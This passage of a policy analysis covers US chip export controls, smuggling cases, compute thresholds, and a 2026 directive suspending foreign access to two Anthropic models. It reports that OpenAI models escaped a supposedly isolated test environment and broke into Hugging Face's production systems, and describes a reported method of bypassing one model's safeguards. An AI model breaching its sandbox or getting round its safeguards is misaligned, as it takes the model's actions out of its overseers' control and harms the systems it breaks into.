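Distillation leaves the clearest trace, because the company whose model is copied has a record of every request. The public hears about it only if that company recognises the pattern and decides to publish. A theft leaves evidence inside the victim's network, though the SolarWinds operation went undiscovered for many months. A state's download of open weights from a public website looks like thousands of others, and the first sign that the state was using the model might be a series of unexplained zero-day attacks.

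## Chip export controls: the rules and the enforcement record

Chips are easier to restrict than AI models, which anyone can download in an afternoon, because a training cluster needs thousands of expensive chips that companies have to make, sell and ship. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to limit what China can buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Russia, Iran and North Korea also face much broader sanctions, so most of the debate about chip rules concerns China.

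### Four years of changing rules

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China chips that were both very fast and quick to exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with chips that had slower connections, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. A year later BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density (TPP relative to chip size), according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). This ended sales of the H800. To make resale harder, BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries and to Chinese companies' foreign branches.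 It had to confirm in May 2026 that the rule on foreign branches still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Biden administration's last attempt was much broader. BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before Joe Biden left office. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with quotas for most countries. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that it covered ordinary products "regardless of use case or cluster size". In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and for the next 18 months it had no replacement.

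US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April, Washington blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed them again in July, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. In December, President Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and more memory, and is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

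A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law. BIS would now judge applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing almost all of them. Each chip must have a TPP below 21,000, and the rule sets conditions on testing and on how many chips a company can ship. The change seems to have had little lasting effect on China's supply, since Nvidia's licensed shipments there had stopped by November.

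### Controls on chipmaking equipment

If the United States blocked only finished chips, China could eventually replace them with its own. The rules of October 2022 therefore also covered the machines that make advanced chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machine, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The Dutch restrictions matter because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and it has never sold one to China. Huawei's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

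In December 2024 BIS restricted more machines, as well as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Companies on the list need a licence to obtain American technology, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

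The memory restriction probably hurts Huawei most, since memory is the main limit on how many AI chips it can make. China's memory makers could ease that limit if they improve faster than Epoch AI expects. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US government had held off putting CXMT, the most important of those makers, on the Entity List.

Huawei has also obtained parts from abroad. In 2024 researchers took apart one of its AI chips and found a component that TSMC had made, apparently for another Chinese customer. In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which made foreign chip factories responsible for checking who had designed the chips they were making. By then Huawei had a large stockpile of foreign parts, so some of its output in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of what China can make by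 itself.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies, and that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for much of this business. Suppliers need one to provide advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives certain customers combined access to more than 12 million TPP. Those customers are companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under an American arms embargo, or owned by companies based there. Data centres that share work over a network count as one towards this limit.

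The supplier has to ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a violation. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also required if another company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. This makes it harder for a spy service to rent through a front company, although the data centre would still have to find out who was behind the front company.

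Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do. It doesn't cover chips in the United States, because they haven't been exported, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. The rule also gives foreign factories fewer ways to treat a Chinese-designed chip as uncontrolled.

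### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit allows a Chinese company to rent a useful number of chips, but far fewer than the 32,000 in the example training run:

1. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12 million by that gives just under 758, so a data centre can offer 757 H100s without going over the limit.
2. At the realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, these chips do about 3 × 10^17 operations a second.
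3. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so in a year they do about 10^25 operations.

A single customer using the whole allowance could therefore complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the lower estimate for a Mythos-class model, in about a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, and a run of 3 × 10^26, Nesov's guess for Fable 5, more than 30. Faster chips don't change these times much, because the customer can rent fewer of them. The allowance covers about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

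The limit is fixed, but the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. If that compute falls sixfold a year, a run that needed 10^26 FLOP in April 2026 would need less than 2 × 10^25 in April 2027, and the same customer could finish it in 21 months. By April 2028 it would take three and a half months. To keep stopping one such run, BIS would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

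A company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. It would need more than 40 of them to get 32,000 H100s, and chips spread across that many sites would be poorly suited to one large training run, in which they have to exchange data constantly. Searching software for flaws is much easier to divide up, so the rule does more to hinder training a model than using one. At $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s running all year cost about $13 million, enough for more than 600 searches the size of Anthropic's OpenBSD search.

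### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to say that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this earlier advice and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it the power to regulate such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Congressman Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

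The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips. BIS can already forbid a sale because of how the buyer will use the chips, and it treats a change to a forbidden use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same building. That argument seems fairly strong for new sales, but it is weaker for a Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully two years ago and now takes on a Chinese customer, because nobody is selling or moving the chips.

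BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. It now reads its 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, and invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable". A company that followed the earlier advice would have a good defence. But few data-centre operators will want to argue with the agency that decides whether they can buy more chips, so the rule may change their behaviour even if a court would reject part of it.

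The government was divided over the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, thought the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had caused the rule.

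China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, which it said broke an understanding between the US and Chinese leaders. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that the announcement came days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and that a truce in the countries' trade dispute expires in January. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

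Beijing could also pressure the companies that must comply. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate American rules. The ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out those measures could be breaking Chinese law, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. If it took the same view of the new rule, a Singaporean data centre that gave an American supplier details of its Chinese customers could face legal trouble in China.

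### Prosecutions and seizures

American prosecutors have won some smuggling cases, but the largest are still allegations. In December 2025 the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that a Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology. Officials had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Prosecutors say the network tried to smuggle at least $160 million in chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips, a sixth of the number in the example. Two other men faced charges but had not been convicted when the department last updated its announcement in January.

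In March 2026, prosecutors announced an arrest in a much larger case, that of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, according to Fortune (2026). If each server held eight chips and cost $300,000, the scheme would have involved about 67,000 chips, twice as many as the example run needs.

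Only one of these cases includes much information about who wanted the chips. An indictment that Fortune (2025) reported in November alleges that China's military sought them for designing and testing weapons and for AI surveillance. The indictment does not mention hacking, and it remains an accusation.

Court cases cover only a small part of the probable total of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $20 billion, 400 times the value of what officials seized in the Houston case. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate is nine times what the example run needs.

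Enforcement seems to make smuggled chips more expensive. If smuggling were easy and safe, competition between sellers would have removed most of the nearly fivefold mark-up on B300 racks in China. Export controls therefore act partly like a heavy tax. A spy service with a large budget can pay it without having to consider, as Alibaba must, whether customers will cover the cost.

### Megaspeed

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that Megaspeed became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia, and that American officials noticed it had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. The mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but the chips might have been in storage or in a building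 that officials didn't know about.

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Several of the most serious claims remain unproven.

| Claim | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
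| Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment | Bloomberg's review of trade records | an estimate |
| It rented computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba | news reports | widely reported; BIS now says some rentals of this kind were illegal |
| It sent chips to China | suspicion of US officials | criminal investigation, no charges; Megaspeed says it obeys the law |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials quoted in newspapers | no finding; China denies it |
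| Her ties to Jensen Huang helped bring about $7.5 billion in chip sales to China | The Information | not confirmed |

On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, including a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or might become involved in diverting chips, Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS can list a company without proving that it smuggled anything. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and denied that its unit had ever diverted restricted chips. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether anyone sent them on to another country.

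Sources also disagree about how much the listing restricts Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, said it would have almost no effect because BIS had left out a designation that extends such listings to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If that is right, the omission affects only slower chips.

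The delay may have mattered more. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS took another 17 months to list the company. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department had wanted the listing for months. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a fight with China. BIS had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). If BIS times its actions around trade talks, a year with little enforcement may reflect good relations with Beijing rather than a lack of violations.

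Nvidia has also tightened its own rules. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in early November Nvidia told data centres that companies from outside China must provide at least 51% of their business. The article also says that B300 chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company.

### Have the controls worked?

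Supporters say the controls have kept China behind and short of computing power. The black-market prices are evidence that the shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. He was admitting a weakness, and his rivals' spending on rented and smuggled chips fits his account, though company bosses often blame governments for their difficulties.

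It is harder to show that the shortage explains why Chinese models are behind. AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, even though the controls stayed in place. Distillation may account for part of the narrowing. Chips also take a year or more to affect what developers release, because companies have to install them, run experiments and train a model. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that Nvidia could sell lawfully until October 2023, so V3's success in December 2024 is weak evidence of whether the stricter 2023 rule worked.

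Opponents argue that the controls encourage China to make its own chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said they had given Chinese companies energy and government support, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. He has a commercial interest, but Huawei has certainly gained customers it would have struggled to win from Nvidia.

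Those customers still need chips that Huawei can't make in large enough numbers. The controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on machines and memory limit its supply. Beijing would probably have pushed for Chinese chips without the controls, though with less urgency. It had been funding a domestic chip industry for years before 2022, and it restricted the H20 when Chinese companies could buy it lawfully. Lutnick's alternative was to sell China weaker chips so that its developers would depend on American technology. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 suggest that it saw this dependence as a risk and preferred to avoid it.

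Opponents also say that scarcity has led Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek did design part of V3's training around the H800's slow connections. But American companies, which have many more chips, have been just as eager to improve efficiency because it lets them do more with those chips. Scarcity may have changed which methods Chinese engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that it made them better than their American competitors overall.

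Opponents of the controls are right that they can't stop China from completing a single training run. The example run needs less than 1% of China's chips, and no plausible improvement in enforcement would remove the other 99%. The controls can still leave Chinese companies with fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, which could keep them some months behind for as long as the controls last. That delay matters to a government looking for zero-days mainly if its targets install fixes quickly.

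The controls may make more difference to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have few known chips and no large domestic chipmaker. But these countries can download GLM-5.3 and run it on a few servers, which no rule on chips can realistically prevent.

### What would have happened without them

Without the controls, China's technology companies would almost certainly have bought many more Nvidia chips, because they had the money and Nvidia already had nearly the whole market. More chips would have allowed more experiments, so their models would probably have been better, but nobody can say whether the lag would now be zero or three months.

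The effect of the controls is hard to measure, partly because the first rule came out weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese companies therefore had almost no time in the AI boom with unrestricted access to chips. The rules then changed so often that companies were always working with some mixture of lawful purchases, stockpiles, smuggled chips and rentals. Chinese policy also changed in response, which makes it difficult to separate its effects from those of the US rules.

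Other countries' progress is a poor guide to what China could have done with unlimited chips. European companies could buy Nvidia's best chips throughout, yet none has caught up with the leading American developers, so chips alone evidently don't produce a leading model. But China has more AI researchers and larger technology companies than any European country, so a comparison with Europe would underestimate what it could have done.

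The November rule could provide better evidence, because it threatens about a fifth of China's compute on a known date. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips after 17 February 2027 and their models fall further behind over the following year, that would support the case for controls. But the companies may get licences, move the work to data centres in the United States, or buy more chips from smugglers. A stable lag would then show only that the rule had failed to reduce their supply, and the effect of a real shortage would still be unknown.

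## Rules on large training runs and on access to models

Export controls limit who can buy chips. Governments can also regulate how people use the chips they have and who may use a finished model. Compute governance means overseeing AI through the computing power it needs. Like export controls, it relies on the fact that a leading model needs thousands of costly chips from a few makers, and chips are easier to track than code or research ideas. A government that knows where the chips are can ask developers to report large training runs, make them apply for permission, or limit the size of the runs.

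Rules on large training runs rely on developers to report honestly or on inspectors who can visit. A ministry that secretly trains a model for its own hackers will try to avoid both reporting and inspection.

### Reporting thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

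*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use a compute threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should update it as the technology changes. Compute is useful for this because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of the most capable models in the world, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some in that group, took less compute than that. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish said relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident at Hugging Face outside the rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's production systems through a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had been running the models with reduced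 safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment.

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 a starting point. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for a future American law. The law would cover only developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

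A state could train a useful model without crossing even the lower threshold. Xiaomi pretrained MiMo Pro with about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored fairly close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If the compute needed for a Mythos-class model was 10^26 FLOP in April 2026 and falls sixfold a year, it will drop below 10^25 in the summer of 2027. At the same rate, a starting figure of 3 × 10^26 would drop below 10^25 in early 2028. Anthropic's proposal allows for this by suggesting that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on what a model can do.

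The spending test would also exempt many secret projects. The example run costs $280–700 million including experiments, below the $1 billion threshold, and a spy service earns nothing from AI.

A hostile state could ignore these laws, so it would hardly need the gaps in them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to models that a company trains and offers only elsewhere, such as in China. The AI Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. It does cover Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, so the EU could learn something about commercial models that Chinese spies might also use.

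### How many models would cross each line

A compute threshold is useful only if regulators can cope with the number of models above it. Kumar and Manning forecast that number by projecting how much computing power the industry will have and dividing it between large and small models as developers did in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method but starts from spending on the largest training run.

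| Threshold | Forecast by | Date | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | end of 2028 | 165 models | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Kumar and Manning | end of 2028 | 81 models | 45–148 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | start of 2027 | about 30 models | 10–80 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | start of 2030 | 235 models | 61–528 |

Both forecasts date from spring 2025, when outsiders thought only about two public models had crossed the 10^26 threshold. The forecasts assume that leading developers will keep making their training runs larger. Anthropic's disclosure that it advanced the frontier without larger runs suggests that the figures for 10^26 may be too high.

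Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of that run, few enough for a small agency to examine. But the threshold would rise with the leaders' spending while the compute needed for a Mythos-class model fell, so a state copying last year's models would soon fall below it.

Epoch AI's forecast leaves out models that are never made public. A secret military model would be missing from the regulators' lists for the same reason.

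### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers can spot a large training run without reading the customer's data. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer is using and how much data passes between the chips. In training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly work in much smaller groups. A customer-check rule would require providers to confirm who the customer is and who owns it, and to report runs above a certain size.

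In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with hacking. A year later President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based. The chip rule of November 2026 makes suppliers ask foreign data centres about their customers, but it does not cover chips in the United States. Under a rule like the 2024 proposal, officials would learn when a Chinese company rents those chips.

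Cloud customers object to the loss of privacy, and providers fear losing business to countries with looser rules. A front company can also lie about who owns it. The checks would probably work best against Iran and North Korea, which have few chips of their own and would have to rent through a front company. An unknown trading firm would attract attention if it wanted 32,000 chips for three months, but not if it wanted five servers to run a downloaded model.

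For China, these checks would mainly affect commercial developers. A Chinese ministry could train on chips inside the country without telling an American provider anything.

### Checks built into chips

Chips could also help officials find out where they are. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server then measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

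maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip in a Singapore data centre could reply to a server in the same city in a millisecond or two. If smugglers moved the chip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive sooner than that, because the signal can't travel any faster.

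The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved or tampered with their chips. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, so the basic method is practical.

Nvidia opposes the further step of building in switches that would let someone disable a chip remotely, arguing in August 2025 that hackers would find and misuse them. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20 chip. A visible tracking requirement would give Beijing another reason to tell companies to buy Huawei's chips.

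Smugglers could disconnect the chips from the internet. The missing replies would alert BIS, but by then the chips might be running in a military data centre. A state with good hardware laboratories might also copy a chip's secret key and use another machine to answer for it. Location checks would therefore be better for early warning about dishonest buyers than for stopping a determined state.

Some researchers have proposed usage checks, in which a chip records its work or cannot join a large cluster without a licence. These would restrict a secret project more, but they would apply only to new chips. China already has more than 100 times as many chips as the example run uses, and Huawei has no reason to add American checks to the chips it makes.

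### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two finished models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version with stronger safeguards, which the company had put on general sale a few days earlier. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

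The government apparently feared that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its full hacking ability. Amazon reported the problem, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger. It described the method as little more than asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other models on sale could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter didn't include enough detail for outsiders to judge. Anthropic also conceded that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so if one narrow weakness were enough for a ban, every leading model would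 have to be withdrawn from sale.

The department gave the order a new legal basis, using its power over emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods away from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown considers the worry about those services reasonable, given what the models could do, but knows of no earlier case in which that rule justified a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide. The department also treated online access to a model as an export, although BIS had advised since 2009 that remote use of software was not one. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

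The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, while exempting open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below that threshold. The June order named two models, so it applied regardless of how much compute they had needed, but officials can only name models they know about.

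On 26 June the department let selected American organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious use, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The department kept the right to bring the licences back.

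### What the directive denied to rivals

The order lasted 18 days and probably did little to hinder hostile cyber programmes. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, including the Opus models that Z.ai later used to improve GLM-5.3's hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out the same month, free for anyone to download.

It did briefly interrupt copying. Fable was on sale for a few days in June and returned on 1 July, which probably explains why people gave two different release dates for it in the argument over Kimi K3.

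A lasting ban on foreign customers might slow China more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. But Chinese developers also benefit from published research, smuggled chips, stolen secrets and conversations between engineers, so the ban would add only part of the extra seven months. It also wouldn't affect GLM-5.3, which other people already have on their machines.

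Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the order with American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Those attempts failed because people could get the software anywhere. The comparison fits open-weight models better than Mythos, because a company can cut off a model that runs on its own servers much more easily than it can recall software.

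### What it cost allies

The order made no exception for friendly countries. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it covered Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Britain asked for an exemption and learned that it had "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026).

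Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. They think the danger to allies' cyber defences lies in the future, because most intruders still get in through basic security failings. Eighteen days without a new model left few networks noticeably less safe. A longer ban would matter more, because Chinese hackers could search European software with GLM-5.3 while the software's owners might be unable to search it with anything better.

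European researchers saw the order as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by threats over trade (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Woodward and Rogoyski suggested combining guaranteed access with open-weight models as a fallback. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US government gave its allies a reason to use models that some American politicians want to restrict when it cut off their access.

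### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced one of the broadest proposals, a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Others in Congress have proposed only to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, which is easier to defend because an agency has good reason not to trust a model from a rival state with its data.

Neither approach would keep a model from Russia, Iran or North Korea. If the United States ordered Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many open-weight models, to remove GLM-5.3, a Russian programmer could still download it from a Chinese website or copy it from a colleague. Meanwhile, American security teams would lose a cheap tool.

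In July 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn rules like California's into federal law and give the government an emergency power to shut models down. Some supporters of open models feared that regulators could use it against them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replied that a law can't let people publish any open model they like and also prevent catastrophic cyber attacks. That is a fair description of the choice for American developers, but only the Chinese government, not an American law, could stop Chinese developers such as Z.ai from releasing their models.

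### An agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China have published no agreement that limits how large a model either country may train. Their one notable commitment on military AI came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2026 Xi called for human control of AI, but in public the two governments mostly exchanged accusations and threats over models and chips. Each has reason to worry about the other's models, which could make a limit attractive, but each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

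An agreement would therefore need verification. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors could take snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat a small part of the training to check that it led from one snapshot to the next.

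The sample could be surprisingly small. Suppose China declared all 3.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress thinks it has at home, and a forbidden run used 32,000 of them, or 0.89%. The chance that 500 randomly chosen chips would include at least one from the run is:

1 − (1 − 0.0089)^500 ≈ 0.99

But sampling works only on chips the inspectors know about. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is about 40 times the number of chips used in the example run. Inspectors would need factory records to narrow that gap, and satellite images or informants to find hidden sites. They would also need ways to check chips that weren't built to keep snapshots.

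This becomes harder as the limit gets lower. The chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would draw only about 3.6 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. backslashN notes that this threatens a proposal called Plan A, which would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods would help the secret projects that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

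*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement later. This seems sensible even if no agreement is close, because developing and testing such tools could take years. Persuading rival governments to admit each other's inspectors may be harder than building the tools, because each would fear that the inspectors were there to steal its models.

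Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for AI companies, based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would not pass these limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit does not account for reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a mix of ability tests, outside auditors based at the companies and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build the next one (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Auditors could catch a company that broke its promise, but they could inspect a military laboratory only if it let them in.

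ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its developers without an agreement and keep much of its lead. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would wait longer for models to learn from. The delay would help cyber defence most if software makers could use the new models during those six months, as the Project Glasswing members used Mythos Preview.
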